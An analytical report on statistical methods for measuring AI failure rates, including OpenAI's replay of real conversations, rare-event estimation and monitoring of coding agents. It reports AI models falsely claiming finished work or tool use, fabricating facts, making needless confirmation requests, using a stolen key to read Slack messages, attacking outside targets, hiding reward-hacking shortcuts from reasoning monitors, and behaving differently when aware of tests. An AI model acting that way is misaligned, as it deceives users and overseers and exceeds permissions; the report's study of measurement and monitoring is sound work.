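An analyst who can grade only 20,000 conversations can find more failures by grading a larger share of the conversations likely to contain them. She then multiplies each failure she finds by the number of conversations it represents. Suppose 10 million conversations contain 2,000 failures, and an automatic risk score flags 100,000 conversations that contain 1,600 of them. If she grades 4,000 of the flagged conversations and 16,000 of the other 9.9 million, each failure counts as 25 in the flagged group and about 619 in the rest.

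| Risky conversations graded | Others graded | Failures found, on average | Standard error, as a share of the true total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 (no oversampling) | 19,800 | 4 | 50% |
| 4,000 | 16,000 | 65 | 27% |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 160 | 32% |
| 19,000 | 1,000 | 304 | 100% |

The last design finds the most failures but gives the worst estimate, because a single failure found among the other conversations would count as 9,900 failures. Dobi and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulation. Sampling in proportion to a risk score made the interval 46% narrower, but emphasizing high scores to an extreme made it 2.9 times as wide as the moderate version, even though a fifth of the sampled items were violations.

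At Pinterest, sampling by risk score raised the share of violations in the sample 6- to 11-fold. With 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day, the company can typically detect changes of 5% to 6.5% between one week and another. Its estimates correlate only weakly with confirmed user reports, which is further evidence that complaints are a poor guide to rates.

The risk score affects only which items the grader labels, so a company can replace it between periods without creating a false trend. When Dobi and colleagues simulated a badly outdated score, the interval grew 63% wider but the estimate stayed accurate. Changing the grader can create a false trend, so the company has to either keep the same grader or relabel both periods with the new one.

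### Outputs too rare to sample

Some failures are too rare to count even with oversampling. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) sets out the general problem of estimating a probability too small to measure by random sampling. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) notes that finding a failure does not establish its probability, so a successful attack on a model does not show how often ordinary users will encounter that failure.

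In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimate how often a model would give a harmful answer if it received the same prompt many times. They alter the model's internal activity to make harmful answers common, then weight each harmful answer by the original model's probability of writing it divided by the altered model's. If the altered model writes a certain answer one time in 10 and the original one time in 10,000, each occurrence counts as a thousandth of a failure. This technique, called importance sampling, matched direct estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It could estimate probabilities around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples, and it also worked on small sets of prompts that invite flattery or hallucination.

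The researchers first showed that testing one answer per prompt can miss failures. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, complied with 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it gave its single most likely answer. Over 10,000 attempts at each request, it complied at least once with 74% of them. For another model, Phi-4, a harmless-looking rewrite of one request raised the estimated chance of a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%. A precise estimate for one prompt is therefore a poor guide to live traffic. The estimation method also requires access to the model's weights, which outsiders rarely have for commercial models.

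Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate the chance that each of many prompts produces a bad output, then look at the ten highest chances. On a suitable scale, the highest chances rise along a nearly straight line as the number of prompts grows, so the researchers extend the line to predict the highest chance in a much larger set. In tests of dangerous chemical and biological information, they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest chance among 90,000, and 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. The method assumes that future prompts resemble the test prompts, and the forecasts can vary with the prompts chosen for the test.

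A company can use a forecast that may be wrong by a factor of ten to learn that a failure will probably appear after release, but not to confirm that a repair halved the failure rate. Reichherzer and colleagues come closer to testing a repair by comparing a model before and after extra training. They reverse and exaggerate the effect of the training until failures are common, measure the failure rate there, and use the probabilities of the sampled failures to estimate the rates for the original versions. With about 1,000 labelled answers, they could estimate rates down to about 1 in 100,000, and 37 of 41 estimates were within a factor of three of direct measurements. That accuracy is enough to confirm a hundredfold improvement but not a halving.

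*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) acknowledges that the field is young. For now, these methods are better for estimating whether a failure's rate is one in a thousand or one in a million than for tracking that rate from month to month.

### Testing many failure modes at once

Suppose a company tracks 20 failure modes and none of them has changed. In a two-sided test at the usual 5% level, each has a 2.5% chance of showing a statistically significant fall. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.975^20, or about 40%. If the company also checks each failure mode in three groups of users and counts it both per response and per conversation, it makes 120 comparisons and can expect about three false improvements.

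The simplest protection is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. With 20 failure modes, a result counts as significant only if its p-value is below 0.0025. To detect a fall from 20 to 10 per 100,000 with the same 80% power, the company would then need about 448,000 exposures in each period instead of 235,000.

A less demanding approach limits the expected share of announced changes that are false. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, recommend methods of this kind for hospitals that run many monitors at once. In the best-known version, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, the analyst sorts the 20 p-values and compares the smallest with 0.0025, the next with 0.005, and so on. If the two smallest are 0.001 and 0.004 and the rest are above 0.05,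 both count as real changes, but only the smallest would pass Bonferroni. With either method, readers need to know how many failure modes the company tested, including the ones that got worse.

Even a real improvement will look too large if the company announces only statistically significant results from small samples. If a sample has 20 failures before a repair, an equally large sample afterwards must have 8 or fewer for the fall to be significant. Every announced fall will therefore be at least 60%, even if the true one is 30%. The company can remove this exaggeration by drawing new samples from both periods for the failure modes that seemed to improve, and reporting only the new figures.

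## Replaying real conversations through the old and new models

In a deployment simulation, a company replays earlier real conversations through a new model before releasing it and counts the failures. If the company also replays them through the old model, it can compare the two on the same real requests. This is useful because the prompts in a fixed test rarely resemble ordinary use, and live traffic changes between the old model's deployment and the new one's.

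Williams and colleagues at OpenAI checked this method against what happened after release. It has five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, and keep each conversation up to and including that message.
2. Have the new model write the next response.
3. Search the new responses automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has defined yet.
4. Fix a grader for each failure mode and apply it to the responses. The share that fail is the forecast of the new model's live failure rate.
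5. After release, apply the same graders to the new model's real conversations and publish how far off the forecast was.

If the company records the forecast before it has any live results, step 5 can prove the forecast wrong. Few other claims about a new model's behaviour can be proved wrong.

The 1.3 million conversations came from the reasoning versions of four models over two weeks in March 2026. About 200,000 each came from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and 700,000 came from GPT-5.4. GPT-5 graded the last response in each conversation in 20 categories. Eleven concern content that OpenAI forbids, such as hate speech, and most of the others concern dishonesty, such as inventing the results of a web search.

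The "fabricated facts" category covers only responses that present something as true although the model's written reasoning indicates that it isn't, so an honest mistake about a court ruling doesn't count. In live use, about 0.3% of GPT-5.4's responses fell into this category, whereas OpenAI had found a major factual error in 11.6% of the standard GPT-5's responses. A fall in this category would not confirm the colleague's claim that ChatGPT invents fewer facts.

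Models rarely mistake replayed conversations for tests. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it labelled 5.4% of real ones and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests. For each conventional test, it labelled at least 98.9% of the attempts as tests.

### How replay and hard-prompt tests compare with live rates

OpenAI's hard-prompt tests use real prompts that made earlier models misbehave, and they cover nine kinds of forbidden content. Over three changes of model, this gave 27 cases in which the researchers could check whether replay and the hard-prompt tests correctly predicted a rise or fall in the live rate. In 13 of these cases, the live rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. Replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of the 13, and the hard-prompt tests did so in 7.

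Three of the tests' six misses concerned extremism. No model had failed any of the extremism prompts, so the tests indicated neither a rise nor a fall, which the researchers counted as wrong. In the 10 remaining cases, replay was right 9 times and the tests 7 times. In the 14 cases with smaller changes, replay was right 8 times and the tests 9 times. That is little better than chance, so neither method is much help in confirming a modest decline.

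The table shows five of the 27 cases. "Wrongdoing" means that the model helped with a request about illegal conduct.

| Failure mode and models | Failures on hard prompts | Replay, per 100,000 responses | Live traffic, per 100,000 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent wrongdoing, GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 | 1.8% → 4.1% | 26.1 → 14.3 | 35.2 → 19.7 |
| Hate, GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 | 15.9% → 2.1% | 37.9 → 27.6 | 38.0 → 17.8 |
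| Sexual content, GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 | 6.6% → 3.9% | 56.2 → 37.8 | 53.0 → 88.7 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing, GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 | 7.7% → 0% | 19.7 → 12.0 | 13.2 → 11.4 |
| Harassment, GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 | 19.0% → 21.0% | 37.6 → 36.5 | 56.0 → 63.4 |

A hard-prompt test can correctly show that a failure has become rarer but overstate the drop. Hateful responses fell by 87% on the test and by 53% in live traffic. GPT-5.4 passed every hard prompt on non-violent wrongdoing, but its failure rate in live traffic was only 14% below GPT-5.2's.

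For sexual content, both the test and the replay showed a fall of a third or more, but the live rate rose by 67%. The replay may still have been right about the model, because people may have asked GPT-5.2 for sexual content more often than they had asked GPT-5.1. Since replay gives both models the same requests, only the live rate shows how often users encounter the failure.

The old model needs replaying too, because the replay set-up can itself change the measured failure rate. GPT-5.2's harassment rate was 56.0 in live use but only 37.6 when the researchers replayed conversations through it. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 36.5, so nearly all of its apparent 35% improvement on GPT-5.2's live rate came from the replay set-up. In live use, harassment rose by 13% with GPT-5.4.

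### Where the forecasts failed

The next table compares GPT-5.4's live rates with its forecasts and with the rates for GPT-5.2, the model before it. All figures are per 100,000 responses.

| Failure mode | GPT-5.2, live | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, live |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45 | 23 | 18 |
| False claims to be working in the background | 16 | 12 | 8 |
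| False claims to have finished the work | 256 | 281 | 259 |
| "Fabricated facts" | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 13 | 11 | 32 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 2 | 35 |

The forecast predicted the threefold rise in false claims about tools almost exactly. It also predicted the fall in needless requests for confirmation. For the last three rows, comparing the forecast with GPT-5.2's live rate would have suggested a fall, but all three rates rose.

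The forecast was furthest off for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while acting as though it had run a search. The live rate was 21 times the forecast (35.2 versus 1.7). The researchers acknowledge that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the current method.

To find the source of the errors, they also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4. That splits each error into two factors:

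live rate ÷ forecast = (live rate ÷ replayed rate on GPT-5.4's conversations) × (replayed rate on GPT-5.4's conversations ÷ replayed rate on GPT-5.2's conversations)

The first factor reflects differences between the replay set-up and the real product, and the second reflects changes in the conversations. The largest errors came mainly from the first factor. With a perfect set-up, the worst remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. The researchers suspect they generated the replayed responses with different software from the live product's, and they have since corrected this. If they are right, forecasts for later models should be much more accurate.

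Across all 60 forecasts for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, predicted and live rates were strongly correlated (0.91 on a logarithmic scale). OpenAI's research summary, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), gives the median error as a factor of 1.5. But a high correlation is easy to get when some failures are hundreds of times more common than others. A forecaster who knew only that hate speech is rarer than false claims about tools would also get a fairly high correlation.

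The researchers therefore compared the GPT-5.4 forecasts with a much simpler prediction, that every rate would stay the same as for GPT-5.2. They scored each prediction by the probability it gave to the number of failures they later counted. Replay scored better in 11 of the 20 categories but slightly worse on average (p = 0.66 for the hypothesis that it was better). "Fabricated facts" had a large influence on the average because common failures weigh most in the score. Without that category, replay would have scored better on average.

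OpenAI emphasises that replay came closer than the no-change prediction in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Looking only at those categories favours replay, because the no-change prediction was by definition off by at least that much. Replay came closer in only three of the nine categories that changed less, and nobody knows before a release which group a failure will fall into.

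The history of the registered analysis also weakens the results. Williams and colleagues registered their forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out. After the release they improved the replay set-up, and they registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the live results. After seeing those results, they found two mistakes in the figures they were comparing replay with, both of which had favoured replay. One was a copying error that put GPT-5.2's rate of "fabricated facts" at 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7.

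| Version of the analysis | Is replay better than assuming no change? | Is replay better than estimates from hard prompts? |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts registered before release | p = 0.64 | p = 0.13 |
| Forecasts registered on 20 April | p = 0.20 | p = 0.006 |
| After the corrections | p = 0.66 | p = 0.047 |

Replay never predicted significantly better than assuming no change. Its advantage over the hard-prompt estimates was significant only for the April forecasts, and the researchers say the final figure of 0.047 should not count as confirmation. They deserve credit for publishing all three versions. OpenAI's summary describes the GPT-5.4 predictions only as pre-registered.

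The live columns also show how much a company's choice of measures matters. With GPT-5.4, 13 of the 20 rates rose, a few only slightly, and false claims about tools tripled. OpenAI could still have truthfully announced that the model made 61% fewer needless requests for confirmation and 48% fewer false claims about background work.

### Variation within the life of one model

Williams and colleagues also tracked live failure rates weekly for the three earlier models. For the typical failure mode, the rate varied more while one model was deployed than it did between that model and the next. For the failure modes that changed most, the differences between models were larger than the variation within one model's deployment.

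Week-to-week variation in the failure rate is a serious problem for before-and-after claims. Suppose a company grades a million responses from the old model's last week and a million from the new model's first week, and a failure drops from 65 per 100,000 (650 failures) to 50 per 100,000 (500 failures). The 95% interval for the fall runs from 14% to 31%, so chance in the sampling can't explain it. But if the old model's weekly rate had always varied between 45 and 70, the old model might also have had a week at 50. The interval measures only the sampling uncertainty in those two weeks, not how much the rate varies from week to week.

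An analyst with many weeks of data from each model can check whether the new model's weekly figures fall outside the old model's range. A large change is also more credible than a small one. The tripling of false claims about tools is hard to dismiss as ordinary fluctuation, especially since the replay had predicted it.

Changes to the models' standing instructions and chance may each explain some of the variation while a model is deployed. If the researchers spread their roughly 200,000 GPT-5.2 conversations evenly over seven and a half weeks, they had about 27,000 a week. A failure with a rate of 50 per 100,000 would appear 13 or 14 times in a typical week, and chance alone would often shift that count by a quarter or more.

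Replaying the same conversations through both models removes the variation that comes from users' requests. The researchers now think they should have used only the most recent conversations for forecasts, instead of conversations from a long period.

### What the replay leaves out

The new model writes only one response in each conversation, and the old model wrote the earlier ones. If the old model flattered someone for ten turns, the new model takes over at the eleventh, even though it might never have let the conversation reach that point. The replay also can't show how the user would have answered the new response. The researchers saw no meaningful improvement when they simulated several turns in early experiments, and the choice of conversations caused much less error than the set-up did. But they studied successive models from one company, and a very different model might lead people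 into different conversations.

One response per conversation is enough to estimate the failure rate, but not to find every conversation that could go wrong. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) tested Gemma 3n, a small open model, on about 5,700 prompts from a safety benchmark. The number of prompts with at least one unsafe answer rose from 84 with five answers per prompt to 290 with many more, while the share of answers that were unsafe was 0.63% both times.

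Sessions in which a model uses tools are harder to replay than ordinary conversations. A coding agent may make hundreds of changes to files and servers in one task, and a company can't let an unreleased model change live systems just to test it. Williams and colleagues therefore had a second model simulate the tools' responses, and tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's own staff. They gave the second model the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. Another model was then shown a real and a simulated continuation and had to pick the real one. It chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time without these aids and 49.5% of the time with them, where 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart.

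The main results cover none of that work. The researchers excluded Codex and developers' use of the API, as well as the traffic that OpenAI leaves out of its live measurements, such as business accounts and conversations with attached files. They also studied only the reasoning versions, so the results don't apply to the faster Instant models.

Replaying conversations cannot show whether very rare disasters are becoming rarer. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. A catastrophe that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing at all in a replay of one million.

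The automatic search for new kinds of failure has had one success. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the researchers found that the search would have caught it before release. They later searched GPT-5.4's live conversations and found nothing new. They concluded that no new failure occurred more than about 3 times per 100,000 responses, assuming that the search detects any failure that appears at least ten times. Calculator hacking is limited evidence for that assumption because it was quite common. A test of OpenAI's monitor for its staff's coding sessions was less reassuring. When OpenAI removed a known category from the monitor's instructions, the monitor gave fewer than half of the severity-3 cases a 3, and staff mainly review cases that score 3 or 4.

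This method also depends on accurate graders. An accurate forecast doesn't prove that the grader is accurate, because the same grader produced both the forecast and the live rate. If it misses half of all failures in both, the forecast will still match the live rate. Measured dishonesty may also fall only because the new model's written reasoning contains less evidence of it, and step 5 won't detect this.

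### Replaying public conversations

People outside OpenAI can't replay its private conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its creators offered people free access to the ChatGPT models of the time if they agreed to share what they wrote. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations through GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 and compared the failure rates with those in live traffic. The replayed rates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations.

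That is surprisingly good for conversations two or three years old, but still too coarse to confirm most declines, since an estimate that is typically off by a factor of 2.4 can't establish that a rate has halved. Using WildChat to predict which of two models would do better on a given failure in live use gave the right answer only 63.9% of the time, even though the errors might partly cancel in such a comparison.

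In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) looked at two more OpenAI models and found that WildChat worked worst for six failure modes connected with tools and longer tasks, including false claims about finished work. The errors for these six were about 37 times as large as for the rest. Two thirds of the replayed conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted only of a greeting. WildChat is therefore a poor way to check whether an agent has stopped falsely claiming to have finished work.

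Outsiders also normally can't see a model's full reasoning. But in the main study, hiding the reasoning from the grader raised the average error for the dishonesty categories only from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold. Outsiders also have to use the models through the API, whereas OpenAI replayed WildChat with the full product's safeguards.

WildChat makes it possible to compare models from different companies. Sheahan and Carroll put 10,000 of its prompts to 15 models from four developers and asked GPT-5.4 to flag any response it considered misaligned. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's automated tool for testing alignment, and the two rankings agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs. The researchers acknowledge that GPT-5.4 might favour OpenAI's models. Using o3 as the grader gave almost the same order, but o3 is also an OpenAI model and could share any such bias.

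Independent researchers have begun to use WildChat in this way. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) ran WildChat prompts through four models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, to see whether failures that users of older models had not noticed still occur. The researchers knew of no comparable public data from current models, so they could not check their results against failure rates in live use.

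Outsiders can test a company's claim by replaying WildChat conversations through the old and new versions of its model, as long as both are still on sale. A large fall in the rate of an ordinary conversational failure would support the claim, and a rise would be a good reason to ask the company for its live figures. Anthropic has also tried letting outside researchers submit questions for its tool for analysing conversations with Claude. The researchers check their set-up on WildChat before the tool is run on any private data. If Anthropic agreed, a partner could use the tool to compare a failure's live rate in two periods.

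### Other developers

Only OpenAI seems to have published both replay forecasts and the live rates that followed. It used the method before releasing GPT-5.5, warning that the estimates were sometimes significantly biased, and used it again for GPT-6 Astra.

The most similar test is in Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic collected internal coding sessions in which Mythos Preview or the older Opus 4.6 had done something destructive without permission, such as deleting files. It cut each session off just before the destructive action and had both models choose the next step. Mythos Preview was less destructive than Opus 4.6 on both models' sessions, though the size of the difference varied greatly between the two sets. Both models acted destructively less than half the time, even though every session had originally gone wrong at that point, which is another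 case of regression to the mean. Because Anthropic chose the sessions for their bad outcomes, the result can't be used to estimate how often either model acts destructively in ordinary work.

*Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how Nubank, a digital bank, uses simulated conversations to screen new versions of its customer service agents. A batch of 100 takes under ten minutes, and such batches have caught failed tool calls and a wrongly configured server. A batch that small is suited to finding common faults, since about one batch in 20 would contain no instance of a failure that affects 3% of conversations. Nubank bases deployment decisions on results with real customers and does not use the simulations to forecast a live failure rate.

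## Ruling out other reasons for a lower count

If an analyst grades random samples from two periods and the failure rate has fallen by more than chance can explain, the model may have improved. But people may also have started making easier requests, or the company may have added a filter. The grader may be missing more failures than before, or the model may now fail in a way that nobody is counting.

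### A change in what people ask

Take a model that fails in 2% of its coding responses and 0.2% of its chat responses. In spring, coding makes up half of its traffic. By autumn, many new users have arrived who only want to chat, and coding makes up a fifth. The overall failure rates are:

spring: 50% × 2% + 50% × 0.2% = 1.1%

autumn: 20% × 2% + 80% × 0.2% = 0.56%

The failure rate has almost halved because the traffic mix (the proportions of different users and tasks in live traffic) changed, while the model stayed the same.

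Direct standardisation removes this effect. Epidemiologists use it to compare death rates in a young country and an old one. The analyst measures the new failure rate separately for each kind of use, then weights those rates by the old period's traffic mix:

standardised rate = sum of (share of traffic in the old period × failure rate in the new period)

For autumn this gives 50% × 2% + 50% × 0.2% = 1.1%, the same as in spring, so the change in traffic mix explains the whole drop. The last column of the table shows a second case, in which the model also gets better at coding.

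| | Spring | Autumn, same model | Autumn, model better at coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding's share of traffic | 50% | 20% | 20% |
| Failure rate in coding | 2% | 2% | 1.5% |
| Failure rate in chat | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Overall failure rate | 1.1% | 0.56% | 0.46% |
| Standardised to the spring mix | 1.1% | 1.1% | 0.85% |

In the last column the overall rate has fallen by 58%, but the standardised rate by only 23%. If the analyst weights both periods by the autumn mix instead, the rate falls from 0.56% to 0.46%, or 18%. Both 23% and 18% are correct, the first for the spring's mix of requests and the second for the autumn's. The analyst should choose which mix to use before seeing the results.

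Standardisation doesn't correct for changes within a category. If coding requests have shifted from long projects to one-line fixes, the coding failure rate will fall for the same reason the overall rate did. Finer categories help, but each contains fewer failures, which makes its failure rate less certain. Suppose coding had shrunk to only 1,000 responses in the autumn sample, with 20 failures. The 95% interval for the coding failure rate would run from 1.2% to 3.1%. Because coding still carries half the weight, the standardised rate could be anywhere from about 0.7% to 1.6%. Grading extra coding responses would narrow that range.

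The analyst also has to sort responses by the user's request rather than the model's answer. Otherwise, if a new model puts code into more of its answers, easy chat requests would move into the coding category and make coding look safer.

A measured rate can change because the conversations have changed. OpenAI measures how often its models reason about being graded or monitored when its staff use them for coding. In the replayed sessions it used to test GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI found a higher rate than it had measured earlier for GPT-5.6, and attributed the difference to a change in the conversations.

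### Randomised rollouts and time series

Standardisation corrects only for recorded differences. A randomised rollout, in effect an A/B test of the old and new models, also balances unrecorded ones. News stories, school holidays and changes to the grader affect both groups of users alike, as long as the company applies the same grader to both.

Assigning users to a model is better than assigning single responses, because a person who uses both models may carry habits from one to the other. The company should also keep counting people in their original group if they switch models. Those who go back to the old model are probably the ones the new model served worst, so dropping them would make the new model look better than it is.

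Many gradual rollouts don't assign users to models at random. In August 2026 OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 Sol to paying subscribers and GPT-5.6 Luna to free users. Comparing live failure rates in those two groups would mix the difference between the models with the difference between paying and free users.

A company that wants to release a model to nearly everyone at once can keep a small random group on the old model. To detect a fall from 20 to 10 failures per 100,000 responses with 80% power, two equal groups need about 235,000 responses each. If the group with the new model is enormous, the group with the old one needs only about 157,000. At ten responses per person per week, 16,000 people would produce enough in a week, though the company would need more people if failures cluster in a few users.

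Random assignment doesn't stop the two groups from later making different kinds of requests. People who find that the new model is good at coding may give it harder coding tasks, which may raise its failure rate. The experiment still correctly measures how often users encounter the failure, but it understates how much better the new model handles a given request, which replay can measure.

If everyone switched on the same day, the analyst can fall back on an interrupted time series. This needs many weekly failure rates from before and after the release, to which the analyst fits:

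expected rate in week t = a + b × t + c × (0 before the release, 1 after) + d × (weeks since the release, 0 before it)

The first two terms describe the level and trend before the release, c is the jump at the release, and d is the change in trend after it.

Suppose failures fall by one per 100,000 every week, from 60 in week 1 to 37 in week 24, and the company releases a new model after week 12. The average is 54.5 before the release and 42.5 after it, so a simple comparison shows a 22% improvement. But the later weeks continue the old line, so both c and d are zero. Whatever was reducing failures had started before the release. The Japanese data on iguratimod had the same weakness, because side effects per patient were already falling in months without a new warning.

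Even a sharp drop in the week of a release may have another cause, because companies rarely change one thing at a time. Anthropic made three separate changes to Claude Code within six weeks in spring 2026, and their effects would have been hard to separate using weekly failure rates. It helps to compare users of the new model with developers who stayed on the old one. If failures fell by 10 per 100,000 on the new model and by 4 per 100,000 on the old model in the same weeks, the release probably accounts for about 6 of the 10. The series also has to be long, because Williams and colleagues found that failure rates varied considerably from week to week even without a new model.

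### Filters and new instructions

Companies deploy a model with filters and standing instructions, and a change to either can lower the count. OpenAI tested its models with and without a confirmation policy, a set of instructions about when to stop and get the user's approval. It placed the models in realistic workplace software, with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, and measured how often they did something harmful that the user had not asked for, such as making an unauthorised purchase.

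| Tasks with a harmful outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Change between models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the policy | 18.8% | 3.4% | −82% |
| With the policy | 8.0% | 3.0% | −63% |

The policy alone cut Sol's rate by 57%. If OpenAI had introduced it between two measurements of live traffic, the drop would have looked like an improvement in the model. The policy made much less difference to Astra, which rarely caused harm even without it. Users get the policy by default, so the second row is closer to what they gained from the new model, while the first row is the better measure of how the model itself changed.

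Changing a few words can matter even more. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulated environment where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the rules did not mention the internet, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 attempts. When the rules excluded it more explicitly, the count fell to 2 of 500. Someone who didn't know about the new wording could mistake this drop for a large change in the model.

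A filter can lower the number of failures users see without any improvement in the model, and it also blocks good answers. Suppose a model produces 40 failures per 100,000 responses and a new filter stops half of them. Users now see 20 failures, but if the filter also blocks 1% of acceptable responses, it withholds about 1,000 good answers to stop the other 20 failures. The company can truthfully say that its product gives users fewer bad answers, but it can't credit the model, and the failures will return if it relaxes the filter. Grading the model's output before it is filtered separates the filter's effect from any change in the model.

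### Fewer visible failures

A count also falls when the same failures become harder to see. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in Cheng (2026), *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, describes a small training run in which researchers could see this happening. The run did not contribute to any product. The failure was that the model took shortcuts, earning a high score without doing the task as intended. The training had put direct pressure on what the model wrote in its reasoning.

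Over the run, terms to do with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in that reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions themselves rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Measuring the problem by how often the model discussed it would therefore have falsely indicated a large improvement.

If the signs in the solutions rose in proportion to the true number of shortcuts, there were 126 shortcuts at the end for every 100 at the start. The number the model didn't mention would have risen from about 11 to 46, while the number it mentioned would have fallen from 89 to 80. That is a drop of a tenth, so most of the 61% fall must reflect the model saying less about each shortcut, or talking less about shortcuts it didn't take.

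In a similar Google run without that pressure on the reasoning, talk of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the pressure probably caused the drop.

OpenAI researchers quoted in Mowshowitz's *The Most Forbidden Technique* had already found that strong pressure on a model's reasoning can hide misbehaviour without ending it. Anthropic has put such pressure on its models' reasoning by accident, as Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, describes in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* ("CoT" is short for chain of thought, the written reasoning). Redwood Research warns that outsiders may not notice when the affected models misbehave, or may mistake deliberate misbehaviour for an accident. It adds that later models could partly inherit the problem if a company uses the affected ones to start their training.

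In the Google run, the researchers could tell the two explanations apart because they had a second measure that did not depend on what the model wrote about itself. Analysts can often find such a measure. For example, if the failure is a false report of finished work, a program can check whether the file exists and the tests pass.

### GPT-6 Astra's serious flags

Most published claims don't include a second measure, so the reader has to ask how much detection would have to change to explain the result. OpenAI's comparison of Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol gives enough figures to work this out.

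OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its staff had given Codex and replayed them with both models. A monitor used the model's written reasoning to rate any misbehaviour in each response from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. In one example, a staff member asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and Astra took a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages.

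Sol received 73 flags at level 3 and Astra received 34. Neither received any at level 4. Astra's count is 53% lower, a ratio of 0.47 with a rough interval of 0.31 to 0.70. That interval treats the results as independent samples, although both models worked on the same tasks. If ten of the tasks had drawn a flag for both models, the interval would narrow slightly, to 0.32 to 0.67. Either way, chance is an unlikely explanation. The shared tasks also rule out a change in use. OpenAI ran each model with its own standing instructions, so the result applies to each model together with its instructions.

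That leaves detection. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol. If false alarms are equally common among both models' flags, then:

true ratio = measured ratio ÷ (recall on Astra ÷ recall on Sol)

| Recall on Astra ÷ recall on Sol | True ratio of serious misbehaviour | 95% interval | True change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.47 | 0.31 to 0.70 | −53% |
| 0.8 | 0.58 | 0.39 to 0.87 | −42% |
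| 0.6 | 0.78 | 0.52 to 1.17 | −22% |
| 0.47 | 1 | 0.67 to 1.50 | none |
| 0.3 | 1.55 | 1.03 to 2.33 | +55% |

The decline would disappear if the monitor's recall on Astra were 47% of its recall on Sol, and below that it would become an increase. For example, if the monitor catches 80% of Sol's serious misbehaviour, the decline would disappear if it caught only 37% of Astra's. The result becomes inconclusive once recall on Astra drops below 70% of recall on Sol, because the interval then includes the possibility of no change.

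Google's training run gives some idea of whether gaps of that size occur. A monitor that relied on the model mentioning its shortcuts could have caught at most 88.8% of them at the start and 63.6% at the end, a ratio of 0.72. With the same ratio, Astra's true improvement would be 35%, and the interval would only just exclude no change. This is an illustration, not an estimate, because Google's run was small and concerned a different failure, and OpenAI is fairly confident that it did not put significant direct pressure on Astra's reasoning in training.

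The milder flags, at level 1 or 2, fell by 30%, from 19.46% of tasks for Sol to 13.62% for Astra. With thousands of flags for each model, chance can't explain this decline, but a change in the grader could. A recall ratio of 0.70 would erase it, whereas the larger decline in serious flags would disappear only at 0.47.

OpenAI could narrow the range a good deal. There are only 107 serious flags, so a few people could read them all and discard the false alarms. To compare recall, OpenAI could have people examine what each model did in a sample of risky tasks, without showing them the monitor's ratings.

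### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, stated or not, that it may be in a test. OpenAI's alignment researchers ask whether this recognition makes the model behave better. If it does, a lower failure count in a test may not carry over to real use, even with a perfect grader.

Williams and colleagues argue that replaying real conversations avoids most of the cues that give a test away, but some remained here. Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness on 9.6% of the Codex tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. The rate was 0.76% in the original sessions, which several models had produced.

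This awareness could explain the whole fall in serious flags, from Sol's 73 to Astra's 34, only if Astra suppressed 39 serious actions on the roughly 5,200 tasks where it showed awareness. That is one in every 133 tasks, more than five times Sol's overall rate of serious actions. A rate that high is possible if the tasks that arouse suspicion are also the most dangerous ones, which is plausible because a tempting opportunity to break a rule can look like a trap.

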